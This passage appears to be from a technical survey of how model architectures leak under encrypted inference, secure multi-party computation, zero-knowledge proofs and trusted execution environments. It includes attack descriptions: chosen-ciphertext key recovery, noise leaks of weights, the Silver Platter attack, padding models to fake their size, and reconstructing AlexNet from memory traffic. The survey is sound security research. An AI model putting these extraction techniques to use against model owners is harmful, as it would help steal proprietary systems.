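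In another attack, the attacker submits ciphertexts of their choosing for decryption and works out the secret key from the results. Bogos and colleagues implemented this attack and recovered the key with the parameters Zhou and Wornell suggested. It would work against an owner who decrypts whatever the evaluator returns as a "prediction" and passes on the result. The remaining attack recovers a secret message from encryptions of that message plus various known numbers. Homomorphic schemes generally offer little protection against someone who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted, so the missing randomness is the more serious fault of this scheme.

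Trask wrote that his approach would also work with other encryption schemes. A stronger scheme would have protected the weights but not the architecture, because the evaluator would still have needed a program with eight hidden units.

### Ciphertexts without the program

Someone who obtains the encrypted weights but not the program, such as the operator of a storage service, can still learn some things about the architecture. If each weight has its own ciphertext, the number of ciphertexts equals the number of weights. In *Efficient CNN Building Blocks for Encrypted Data*, Jain, Nandakumar and colleagues (2021) used this layout for an image-recognition network whose convolutional layers slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture. They stored each kernel as a grid of ciphertexts of the same dimensions, so anyone who saw the grid would know the kernel's size.

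Packing several weights into each ciphertext makes the count less precise. A common CKKS setting gives each ciphertext 32,768 slots for numbers, so the 101,770 weights of the digit network would fit into four ciphertexts. An observer who assumed tight packing would conclude that the network had between 98,305 and 131,072 weights. With 784 inputs, ten outputs and one hidden layer, the hidden layer could then have anywhere from 124 to 164 units. If the owner left slots empty or repeated some weights, the observer would know only the upper limit.

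The encryption parameters contain information about depth. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's multiplicative depth as the largest number of multiplications that must happen one after another. In CKKS, each multiplication normally uses up part of the ciphertext's modulus, which is a large product of primes. The number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support grows roughly in line with the number of primes left. Mann and colleagues explain that an owner who knows the circuit in advance can choose parameters just large enough for it and avoid bootstrapping, the computationally intensive step that refreshes a ciphertext.

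For the digit network with encrypted weights and an unencrypted picture, each of the two layers needs one multiplication in sequence, and Trask's degree-five polynomial between them needs three more, for a total depth of five. Another hidden layer of the same kind would raise the total to nine, so parameters that allow a depth of only five rule it out. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes how some schemes attach a label to each ciphertext to track the depth used so far.

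This limit disappears once the evaluator uses bootstrapping, because the encryption parameters then only have to support the computation between two bootstrapping steps. Large Transformers need bootstrapping, so the encryption parameters reveal little about how many layers they have.

### When the owner runs the network

More commonly, the owner runs an unencrypted network on the user's encrypted data, which protects the user. The abstract of *Crypto-Nets* (2014) gives the example of a hospital that wants a cloud service to predict which patients will need readmission, but is not allowed to reveal their files.

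In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) tested this arrangement on handwritten digits. Their network reached 99% accuracy and made about 59,000 predictions per hour on a single PC. One run took 250 seconds, whether it processed one picture or about 4,100 packed into the same ciphertexts, so the high throughput depended on processing many pictures at once.

The owner also evaluates the network here, so the circuit never has to leave the owner's machine. This makes the architecture much easier to keep secret, but papers on recent systems rarely claim to hide it from the user. *Cerium* (2025), a system for running large encrypted models on several GPUs, assumes that the architecture is public and excludes from its threat model anything the pattern of execution might expose, including the model's identity or architecture. *EI-DDLGN* (2026) doesn't consider the model's confidentiality.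 *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) aims to hide the model's parameters from the client, a narrower goal than hiding its architecture.

The user may need part of the architecture to prepare the input. In Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts, the client splits its prompt into tokens and looks up the vector for each token before encrypting anything. This requires the model's table of token vectors, and the length of each vector is the hidden dimension. Llama's table is public, but an owner who used the same method for a secret model would reveal its hidden dimension to every user.

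The user also generates the keys and so must know the encryption parameters, which limit how deep a network can be if it runs without bootstrapping. The server needs a separate key for each distance by which it rotates a ciphertext directly. If it requests only the distances its circuit uses, the user can try to infer layer sizes from them. Requesting a standard set of distances would avoid this but require some extra rotations.

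Running time also gives a clue to the architecture. A fixed homomorphic circuit performs the same operations for every input, so its running time depends mainly on the circuit and the hardware. A user who doesn't know how many GPUs the owner has can't infer the number of layers from the time with much confidence. But if one of the owner's models consistently takes longer than another, that would suggest it is larger.

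### Noise and circuit privacy

The noise in the returned ciphertext can also contain information about the circuit, and whoever has the secret key can separate the noise from the answer. Suppose a simplified scheme multiplies each message by 1,000 and adds noise before encrypting it. A user encrypts the numbers 4, 2 and 5 with noise of 1, 10 and 100, which gives 4,001, 2,010 and 5,100. The network's owner multiplies them by its secret weights, 3, 7 and 2, and adds the results. The user decrypts the total and finds 36,273. The answer is 36, and the digits of the remaining 273 are the three weights in reverse order.

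An honest user's noise is random and wouldn't reveal the weights as directly. But each query would give the user another equation, and with enough of them the user could solve for the weights. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) describes a similar practical attack on a protocol for comparing private lists, in which the person who decrypted the result could recover the other side's data from the noise.

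A neural network mixes the noise from many layers, which makes the weights much harder to recover. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) left out additional protection against noise leaks partly because its computation was similarly deep, and because the server's data was far larger than the information the noise could carry. This argument is reasonable for a network with billions of weights, but less reassuring for an architecture, because seven bits are enough to specify any number of layers up to 128.

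Fu, Lin and Inge (2018), in *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing*, warned that noise could reveal information about a proprietary algorithm. Their own program had a simpler leak, through the size of its ciphertexts. In the scheme they used, a fresh ciphertext consists of two polynomials, and each multiplication by another fresh ciphertext adds one. They omitted relinearization, the step that shrinks the ciphertext again, because their circuits were shallow. A user could therefore count the polynomials in a result to find out how many encrypted values the owner had multiplied together.

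Circuit privacy is the guarantee that the user learns nothing about the circuit from the returned ciphertext except its output. Formally, for a circuit f and an input x,

Enc(f(x)) ≈ Eval(f, Enc(x)),

where the sign ≈ means that the two ciphertexts have practically the same probability distribution. The result must look as if someone had simply encrypted the answer. *eurocrypt 2016 sanitization of fhe* (2016), a blog post about a conference talk, gives the example of a tax consultant who works on a client's encrypted finances and wants to keep the method secret.

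*SoK* (2021), a survey of software for writing encrypted programs, points out that homomorphic encryption doesn't provide circuit privacy by default. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* reported that two popular libraries, Lattigo and Microsoft's SEAL, lacked it. In *Circuit Privacy*, a thread on the forum of the encryption company Zama, nmain asked whether users could learn a company's model from encrypted results. The answer began by confirming that TFHE, the scheme in question, "is not circuit private".

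The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the owner adds a large random number to the result before returning it. In the simplified example, the owner could hide the 273 by adding a random number of up to a trillion. The user could then recover the answer only if the messages had been scaled up by far more than 1,000. Flooding therefore requires larger encryption parameters, which slow everything down. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* considers the overhead insignificant once the parameters are large enough, but *Private Collection Matching Protocols* leaves flooding out because of the overhead.

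Flooding doesn't deal with differences in ciphertext size. *Optimal Communication Unbalanced Private Set Union* (2024) therefore combines it with a step that shortens the result as far as correct decryption allows. In *Sanitization of FHE ciphertexts* (2016), Ducas and Stehlé proposed instead to remove traces of the computation by combining bootstrapping with fresh randomness. They wrote that their method hardly affects the scheme's parameters. But *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*, which presents a newer method, calls existing methods for TFHE "highly impractical".

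These methods also assume that the user follows the protocol. The proof for flooding covers only honestly generated keys and freshly encrypted inputs, and a user who wants to learn the architecture has a reason to send other keys or ciphertexts. Cryptographers have designed schemes that remain circuit-private against such users, but the common libraries don't include them. Circuit privacy also applies only to the returned ciphertext, so the user can still examine the encryption parameters and time the response for clues about the architecture.

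### A host that is neither owner nor user

Many model owners run their networks on rented computers. Jain and colleagues describe a start-up that offers predictions through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The cloud company then runs the network, and it may have no right to see the start-up's weights or the user's data. Jain and colleagues encrypted both under the user's public key, but they mention in a footnote that the cloud company can still read the architecture.

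Using the user's key also creates a new risk to the weights, because the user can decrypt them if the cloud company passes them on. The owner must encrypt the whole network again for each new user.

An alternative is multikey encryption, in which the owner and the user each encrypt their part under their own key and must cooperate to decrypt the result. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) showed that a dishonest host could still get the weights to the user. The host returns a ciphertext that contains the weights instead of the prediction, and the owner, who can't tell the difference, helps decrypt it. The paper calls this the Silver Platter attack because the user receives the exact weights with almost no effort.

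In one proposal, the owner hides a test in the same ciphertext. The owner secretly fills some of the slots with random inputs to a second function, whose correct answers it already knows. The host computes both functions without knowing which slots belong to which. The owner helps decrypt the prediction only after the user has shown that the test answers are right. For a network with 32,000 parameters, the test reduced the number of inputs that fit into a batch by only 0.2%.

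The test protects the weights from a dishonest host but doesn't hide the architecture. It even requires the second function to have the same form as the first. Sperling and Kulkarni's privacy goals include hiding the input, the parameters and the result from the host, but not the network's layout. Encrypting more of the data therefore doesn't help an owner who rents a server keep the architecture secret from the host.

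### What encrypted inference costs

Encrypted inference has become much faster, especially for Transformers. THOR, a 2025 system, needed 602 seconds on one GPU to run BERT-Base, a small language model that analyzes text. A compiler called TurboFHE, built by You and colleagues, automatically divides an encrypted program among several GPUs. With it, THOR's method took 24.6 seconds on one A100 and 4.94 seconds on eight H100s.

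They also ran Llama 3 8B on a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens. Their times cover only processing the prompt, not generating an answer. The table also includes Themis, which ran the same model on a prompt of the same length.

| Network | System | Hardware | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | THOR | One A100 | 602 |
| BERT-Base | TurboFHE | One A100 | 24.6 |
| BERT-Base | TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 4.94 |
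| Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | Themis | One H100 | 366.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | TurboFHE | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 |

All of these systems encrypt the user's data but leave the weights readable, so their times apply when the owner runs the network. The network would run more slowly if the owner encrypted the weights and sent them to someone else to run.

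*Fiona* (2026) distinguishes between multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number and multiplying two ciphertexts. The fully connected layers need only the first kind of multiplication if the weights are readable. Encrypting the weights makes nearly every multiplication by a weight one between two ciphertexts, which takes substantially more computation and usually requires relinearization afterwards. Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* calls multiplying two ciphertexts "orders-of-magnitude slower", though the company gives no measurements. A readable input helps only in the first layer, because that layer's output is encrypted.

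In the method that Jain and colleagues used, sliding one 5 by 5 kernel of encrypted weights across an encrypted image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 14,400 multiplications between ciphertexts, and a convolutional layer normally has many kernels.

Memory is another obstacle to encrypting the weights. With the parameters from You and colleagues' bootstrapping test, a full-size ciphertext takes up about 25 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. At that size, the eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B would need about 6 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes in the usual two-byte format. Themis needed less than 59 gibibytes of GPU memory for its whole computation. An evaluator can store weights compactly and convert them as needed only if it can read them.

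Zama concludes that a company should keep the model unencrypted on a server it trusts and encrypt only the user's data. Zama sells encryption software, but this advice doesn't obviously favor its products. The advice also suits an owner who wants to protect the architecture, but it doesn't help one whose customers insist on running the model themselves.

### Networks redesigned for encryption

The evaluator may not see the owner's best architecture. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so a network cannot use ReLU or other functions that require comparisons or division. *Crypto-Nets* changes both the activation functions and the training method for this reason. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) lists architectures designed for encryption among the main reasons encrypted inference became more practical.

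Jain and colleagues had to limit the depth of their network because their software had no bootstrapping for CKKS. They replaced the ReLU function with

g(u) = 0.47 + 0.50u + 0.09u²,

for values of u between about −1.4 and 1.4. For an input of 1 this gives 1.06, close to ReLU's 1. For an input of 0 it gives 0.47 instead of 0. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values, with an average. An owner who ordinarily uses deep networks with ReLU and max pooling could deploy a network like this and reveal little about its better designs. It would also be selling a weaker product.

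The compromise is smaller for recent Transformers. Themis also replaces Llama's nonlinear functions with polynomials, but it keeps each polynomial within a set error over the function's normal input range. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial and therefore more computation, so Themis narrows the range by placing a fixed prefix before the prompt and mathematically rotating the weights to spread out unusually large values. The model keeps all 32 layers, and the polynomials are close enough to the original functions that an expert could probably identify which functions they replace.

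TurboFHE also follows the original closely, with a relative error of 0.00035 in the final hidden vectors. If an owner translated a secret Transformer this way and encrypted its weights, the evaluator would see the real number of layers, their widths and the layout of the attention step. As these translations improve, owners can rely less on the encrypted version to hide their best design.

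## Secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs

A model owner who runs its own network on encrypted data can keep the architecture on its own machine. In secure multi-party computation, the owner and the user each carry out part of every layer, so the user has to know what each layer requires. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner runs the network alone, but the user checks the answer against a description of the computation that normally includes the architecture.

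### One layer between two parties

Chen and Khisti (2024), in *SECO*, describe how a two-party protocol called DELPHI works through a network layer by layer. DELPHI does the slow homomorphic computation before the user has an input and relies on secret sharing afterwards. Take again the unit with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4, whose weighted sum is 7, and let it be a whole layer. (Real protocols draw their random numbers from a very large range.)

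In the preparation phase, the user draws a random mask with one number for each of the layer's inputs, say 1 and 9, encrypts it, and sends it to the owner. The owner applies the weights to the encrypted mask, which gives an encryption of −15, and subtracts a random number of its own, say 10. The user decrypts the result and keeps −25.

When the real input arrives, the user subtracts the mask and sends the owner 4 and −5. The owner applies its weights and adds its random number, which gives 12 + 10 + 10 = 32. The owner's 32 and the user's −25 add up to 7, but neither party knows this. If F stands for the layer's weights, x for the input, r for the user's mask and s for the owner's random numbers, the two shares always add up correctly:

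[F(x − r) + s] + [Fr − s] = Fx.

The activation function needs a separate sub-protocol because ReLU depends on whether the sum is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share. DELPHI uses a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit of simple logic gates that the owner prepares and the user evaluates. The owner gives each wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's truth table so that one label from each incoming wire unlocks exactly one label for the outgoing wire. The user obtains the labels for its own share by oblivious transfer, in which the owner offers both labels for each bit and the user receives one without the owner learning which. The user then evaluates the circuit gate by gate. The circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU and subtracts the user's mask for the next layer. If ReLU outputs 7 and the mask is 12, the user gets −5 and sends it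 to the owner to begin the next layer.

For the digit network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, the user would draw 784 random numbers, receive 128 numbers back, evaluate 128 ReLU circuits, draw another 128 random numbers and receive ten. The user would then know the whole architecture but none of the weights. Chen and Khisti also explain that the user learns each layer's shape and the total number of layers because the user has to generate randomness for every linear layer.

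The amount of data exchanged also depends on the layers. In *Falcon*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) examined protocols in which the client encrypts its share of each layer's input and the server returns an encrypted, masked output. When they ran the small image network MobileNetV2 with the existing Cheetah framework, the linear layers exchanged 498 megabytes, of which 468 went from the server to the client. In their formula for communication, this return traffic grows with the number of ciphertexts and the number of output values in each. Even a client that did not already know the design could therefore estimate layer sizes from the byte counts.

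The number of messages can reveal the activation function. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023) studied CrypTen, a library that computes ReLU by converting the shares into bits, reading the sign bit and converting it back. They counted nine rounds of communication per ReLU. A polynomial of degree four takes two rounds in the same library and one in a protocol they designed. Their aim was to save time, since activation functions can take up to 93% of the total time, but the difference in rounds would also show a user which kind of function the network uses.

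In practice the user doesn't have to infer any of this, because its software needs a list of the steps to take part. Mann and colleagues conclude that protocols with messages after every layer leak the number and types of layers, while protocols with messages only at the beginning and end can keep them secret. Using few messages isn't enough on its own, though, because a user who receives one large garbled circuit for the whole network still sees how its gates connect.

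### What the protocols treat as public

Papers on two-party inference state that they don't hide the architecture. Xu and colleagues treat the number of layers and their "types, dimensions, and bit widths" as public to both parties. Diaa and colleagues assume that both parties know the type and dimensions of each layer, the range of numbers used in the computation, and the mean and standard deviation of the training set. The client presumably needs the mean and standard deviation to rescale its image the way the network expects.

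Recent protocols for Transformers also treat the architecture as public. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* has one of the longest lists of public information. Its "public algorithm metadata" includes the architecture, the matrix dimensions, the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), the encryption parameters, and the sizes and timing of messages. *SecDTD* (2026), which saves time by dropping tokens during the computation, assumes that both parties know the architecture. *DegreeSpar* (2026), a method for compressing Transformers, assumes that they also know the "public execution configuration". It warns that if the compression depended on the user's input, the number or position of the remaining operations could leak information.

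These protocols generally assume that both parties are honest but curious, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. A user can therefore learn the architecture while following the protocol.

Few of these papers argue for the assumption. SecDTD, DegreeSpar, *EncFormer* and Diaa and colleagues cite earlier work that made it. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) does argue for it, on the grounds that both parties need to know the architecture "to interactively execute the protocols".

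An owner can take the user out of the protocol by using two servers that belong to different companies. The user splits the input into two shares, sends one to each server and later combines their answers. The input stays secret only if the servers don't collude, so Mann and colleagues suggest that two competing cloud providers could run them. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses this arrangement for language models and treats the architecture as public. The user no longer needs to know the layers, but both server operators do, because they compute every layer. An owner who worries more about cloud companies than about customers would be worse off.

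### Hiding the later layers from the user

Chen and Khisti disagree with the usual view that the architecture can be public. They call its exposure "problematic when the model's structure is intended to remain confidential", and say that this intention is common for large language models. They also write that purely homomorphic protocols protect the structure, but this is true only if the model owner runs the network, because anyone else running it needs the circuit.

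The SECO protocol hides part of the architecture by splitting the network. A gateway server holds the first few layers and runs them with the user, as in DELPHI. Two remote servers hold the remaining layers, with each weight split into two random shares, neither of which reveals the weight on its own. The three servers process these layers together and return an encrypted answer through the gateway. The user learns the layout of the gateway's layers, but not the total number of layers or the design of the rest.

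Chen and Khisti tested SECO on ResNet32, an image-recognition network that they count as 62 layers. With only two layers on the gateway, the user had to stay online for about a tenth as long as with DELPHI. The user's communication during this phase fell by a factor of up to 18.5, although the total across all parties was higher than with DELPHI. Hiding most of the architecture therefore reduced the burden on the user by moving work to the servers. SECO supports only convolutional networks, so this evidence doesn't extend to the language models that motivated its design.

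Whoever runs the servers can still see the architecture. In SECO's threat model, the service provider owns the gateway and outside companies run the remote servers. Those companies hold random shares of the weights, but they need the dimensions of every layer they compute. The security proof therefore assumes that an attacker who controls the gateway and one remote server knows the input and output sizes of all the layers.

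SECO keeps the user's data secret as long as at least one of its three servers is honest. The owner could keep the architecture from outsiders by running all three itself, but it could then combine their masks and read the intermediate results. Protecting the user's data from the owner therefore depends on outside companies, which see the architecture.

### Proving that an answer came from a particular model

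A user may also doubt that the owner ran the promised model at all. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. The owner first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them, and can then provide a proof for any answer. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the user's check as

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

where A is the architecture, x the prompt, y the answer, Com(W) the commitment to the weights W, and π the proof. The user should accept if some weights match the commitment and make the architecture A produce y from x. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the corresponding guarantee for zkCNN, a proof system for image-recognition networks: an owner shouldn't be able to get a proof accepted for a prediction that the committed model doesn't make.

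The user never sees the weights W but needs the architecture A to check the proof. Gong and colleagues include in A the layer layout, the widths, the number of attention heads, and the methods for normalization and encoding word order. All of these are built into the circuit that the user checks the proof against.

The unit with weights 3 and −2 shows why. Suppose the user knows that the inputs were 5 and 4 and the answer was 7. The owner proves that it knows two committed numbers that satisfy

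5w₁ + 4w₂ = 7.

The equation shows that the unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, but it doesn't reveal the weights, since −1 and 3 would also satisfy it. A proof system can express the ReLU function in a similar way. If u is the sum and z the output, the conditions z(z − u) = 0, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ u hold only when z is the larger of u and 0. The owner can keep u and z secret, but the user knows the conditions and can recognize the function from them.

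The formal definition in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) likewise requires both parties to submit the same circuit. The prover also submits a secret, and the verifier learns only whether the secret satisfies the circuit.

Such proofs are now possible for fairly large language models. Gong and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. zkGPT takes about 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. ZK-DeepSeek, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), produces proofs of the same size for every model, so the size of a proof need not reveal anything about the network.

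Most systems nevertheless give the verifier the architecture. *TeleSparse* (2025) and *zkComposer* (2026) both assume that it is public and cite earlier work that did the same. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the verifier knows the number of layers, which layer each neuron belongs to and which neurons connect to which. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing proofs for convolutional networks hide the parameters but reveal the entire design, including the number and sequence of layers, the kernel sizes, the strides (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the residual connections, which carry data past one or more layers.

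One proof system, developed mainly for convolutional networks, hides the architecture as well. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal by combining proofs for individual matrix operations into a proof for the whole network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that hiding the architecture usually makes the proof more complex and rules out optimizations designed for a particular network. Private function evaluation, which keeps the function secret in multi-party computation, has a similar tradeoff.

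Some companies may try to hide the architecture by not publishing the circuit. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that keeps the model and the circuit on its own server and gives clients only the proof and the public statement. Clients can check the proof with a short verification key that the service derives from the circuit. But a client who has never seen the circuit can't tell which program the key verifies. It could be a program that always returns the same answer, so the client has to trust the owner or someone who has inspected the design. The paper also points out that zero knowledge covers only the proof, and someone running another program on the owner's machine may learn about the architecture while the machine computes the proof.

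### Auditing a model without seeing its design

An auditor might want to know whether a company trained a model on copyrighted books, or whether a recommendation system suppresses certain posts. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) explain that companies and their critics often can't agree on an auditor, because the auditor would need access to trade secrets, expert knowledge of machine learning and strong security against leaks. Multi-party computation could replace the auditor, but they estimate that training an eight-layer image network with a version that withstands cheating could require sending up to five petabytes of data and cost $450,000 in transfer fees.

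ZkAudit uses zero-knowledge proofs. A company publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and model weights, along with proofs that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then choose a function of the data and weights, such as a test for particular copyrighted works, and the company returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The cost was as low as $10 for a recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier.

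ZkAudit keeps the data and weights secret "but not architecture", which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name as one of its two main limitations. It also reveals part of the training method. The company proves the training one batch at a time, and each proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update rule. An auditor can therefore see that the company used stochastic gradient descent and which layers it left unchanged. The company posts a separate commitment for every training example, which reveals the size of the dataset.

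Many audits don't require the auditor to know the architecture. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that companies attach proofs to their benchmark results, together with a hash of the weights. A user who later distrusts an answer can ask the company to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. This would expose a vendor that tunes a model for safety, publishes its safety scores and then sells a version without the tuning. The auditor only has to know that the tested model and the one in use are the same. But the proof system still reveals the general type of network, such as whether it is convolutional or a Transformer. South and colleagues suggest that later versions could disguise details like the number of layers, though this would make the proofs larger.

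The architecture matters more when the auditor wants to confirm a claim about the model's size, but even a fully public architecture isn't enough to confirm it. Gong and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider can declare a large model and run a small one. A Transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention and feedforward steps to its input. If the last weight matrix in each of these steps is all zeros, the layer passes its input on unchanged. The provider can therefore insert layers that do nothing, commit to the padded network and serve answers from the smaller model inside it. The proofs are valid because the padded network would give the same answers. Gong and colleagues use a related construction to make a model look wider than it is.

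An honest owner could use the same trick to protect its design by declaring a larger architecture and proving its answers for that one. This would reveal only an upper limit on the real number of layers and their widths. The proofs would take longer, and an auditor who needed the true size would require separate evidence. The padded version would work just as well for checking a benchmark score or confirming that the owner still serves the model it tested.

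## What encrypted memory and data transfers show in trusted hardware

In the cryptographic protocols, whoever runs or checks a secret network usually needs its circuit, because the encryption covers only the numbers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the network inside the chip and runs it as an ordinary program, so the owner can encrypt the program along with the weights, and the machine's operator never needs a list of layers. But the operator still controls everything around the chip, and can see when encrypted data moves, how much moves and sometimes where it goes. Researchers have reconstructed whole architectures from such observations on older or simpler hardware. On NVIDIA's H100, the most detailed public study found that some of the same kinds of information are exposed, but it did not recover an architecture from them.

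### What the hardware encrypts

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models inside two of Intel's TEEs. SGX protects a single application, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Both prevent the cloud company's administrators and their software from reading the memory contents. Those contents include the architecture, either as program code or as a configuration file that tells a general-purpose program which layers to build.

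TDX doesn't automatically protect data on disk. Chrapek and colleagues point out that users have to encrypt the file system themselves. An owner who encrypted the weights but left the configuration file readable would reveal the architecture before the network ran.

TEEs reduce throughput only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% for well-configured systems on the newer B200. These small losses make trusted hardware the obvious choice for an owner who has to run a large model on someone else's machine.

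Memory encryption hides what a processor stores but not necessarily where it stores it. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the usual method. If U is a block of readable data, the processor writes

V = U ⊕ AES_k(PA ‖ VN)

to external memory. AES is a standard cipher with the secret key k, PA is the block's physical address, and VN is a version number that goes up with every write. The symbol ‖ joins the two numbers, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits in a way that the processor can undo if it knows one of them. Because the version number changes, the same data looks different each time the processor writes it.

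An ordinary memory chip needs an address to find the right cells and has no key to decrypt one, so addresses reach it unencrypted. Someone with a probe on the wires can record the time and address of every access and whether it was a read or a write. This is a side channel, meaning that information leaks through how the computation runs rather than through its output.

Neural networks produce unusually clear records of this kind. For each layer, an accelerator (a chip specialized for such calculations) fetches the inputs and weights from external memory, computes the outputs and stores them again. *MgX* uses this regularity to work out the version numbers from the accelerator's position in the network instead of storing them, which cuts the overhead of memory protection from 20–30% to under 1%. The same regularity makes the addresses easier to interpret. *MgX* lists inputs, outputs, training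 data and weights as the information to protect, but not the architecture.

### Reconstructing AlexNet from memory accesses

In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh showed that an attacker could infer a network's structure even when the accelerator running it encrypted its memory. The attacker could feed images to the accelerator and watch its accesses to external memory, but could not read the data.

The attacker first finds the layers. When the accelerator finishes a layer, it writes the outputs to a region of memory and then reads the same region as the input to the next layer. It reads the weights but never writes to them. A region that the accelerator writes and then reads therefore marks the boundary between two layers. If a later layer reads the region again, the network has a connection that bypasses the layers in between.

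The sizes of the regions limit what each layer can be. For example, the first layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is convolutional. Each of its square filters, or kernels, has a separate grid of weights for every color channel. The layer has 154,587 inputs, 34,848 weights (not counting biases) and 290,400 outputs.

The attacker supplies the pictures and so knows that the inputs are 227 × 227 pixels in three colors. If the layer has K filters of width F and produces an output of width W for each, then

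3F²K = 34,848 and W²K = 290,400.

Dividing the second equation by the first, after removing the factor of 3, gives W² = 25F², so the output must be five times as wide as the filter. The first equation also requires F² to divide 11,616 evenly, so the filter width must be 1, 2, 4, 11, 22 or 44.

The stride S, the filter's step size, narrows this down further. Designers often add P rows of zeros, called padding, around the picture. The output width is then

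W = (227 − F + 2P)/S + 1,

with the fraction rounded down. The table shows the strides that fit each width if the padding is narrower than the filter.

| Filter width | Number of filters | Output width | Possible strides | Multiplications, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,616 | 5 | 46 to 56 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2,904 | 10 | 23 to 25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 726 | 20 | 12 | 13.9 |
| 11 | 96 | 55 | 4 | 105 |
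| 22 | 24 | 110 | 2 | 422 |
| 44 | 6 | 220 | 1 | 1,687 |

Designers normally avoid a stride larger than the filter because it would skip some pixels, which rules out the first three rows. Of the remaining three candidates, the true width is 11. The other two would need four and sixteen times as many multiplications, so an attacker who roughly knows the chip's speed could probably exclude them by timing the layer. Hua, Zhang and Suh used both timing and memory accesses.

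AlexNet follows this layer with max pooling, which shrinks the output, and many chips do the pooling before they write anything to memory. On such a chip, the attacker sees 69,984 outputs instead of 290,400. This number rules out widths 1, 2 and 4 but leaves the pooling uncertain. Hua, Zhang and Suh were left with two possibilities for the layer. Both had filters of width 11 and a stride of 4, but one pooled over windows three values wide and the other over windows of four.

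For the whole of AlexNet, the attack produced 24 possible structures. After training, their accuracies ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and three of the alternatives beat the original's 57.3%. A thief who wants a good network therefore doesn't have to identify the original structure.

Training 24 versions of a large language model would be far too expensive, but an attacker may not have to train them fully. SqueezeNet, a more compact network, is built from repeated modules. The observations fit 329 combinations if the modules can differ, but only nine if they are all the same. Three passes through the training data were enough to show clear differences in accuracy among those nine, compared with the roughly 70 passes SqueezeNet's designers had used. Most Transformers also repeat the same kind of layer, so assuming identical layers would help an attacker there too.

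Some accelerators even leak information about the weights. ReLU produces many zeros, and these chips save time by not writing them to memory, so the number of writes depends on the data. Suppose an attacker probes the unit with weights 3 and −2 from the earlier examples, holding its second input at 6 and slowly raising the first. When the first input passes 4, the weighted sum becomes positive and the attacker sees a write. Since 4 times the first weight must cancel 6 times the second, the attacker learns that the second weight is −2/3 of the first. Hua, Zhang and Suh identified this leak without breaking the encryption. An accelerator can avoid it by writing every value, including the zeros.

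The attack on the architecture works best if each layer's data leaves the chip. If the accelerator keeps intermediate results in its own memory or computes several layers together, some layer boundaries don't show up in the recorded memory accesses. An owner can also disguise the accesses, for example by shuffling addresses and adding dummy reads and writes, as Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava proposed in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

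### Later attacks on GPUs and accelerators

GPUs are harder to observe than simple accelerators. A single layer may run as more than ten separate GPU programs, and a whole network as anywhere from 65 to 1,500. The GPU's caches also keep some of the data off the memory bus. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) treats this like speech recognition. An attacker who can't identify a layer can often guess it from its neighbors, just as a listener can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the sentence.

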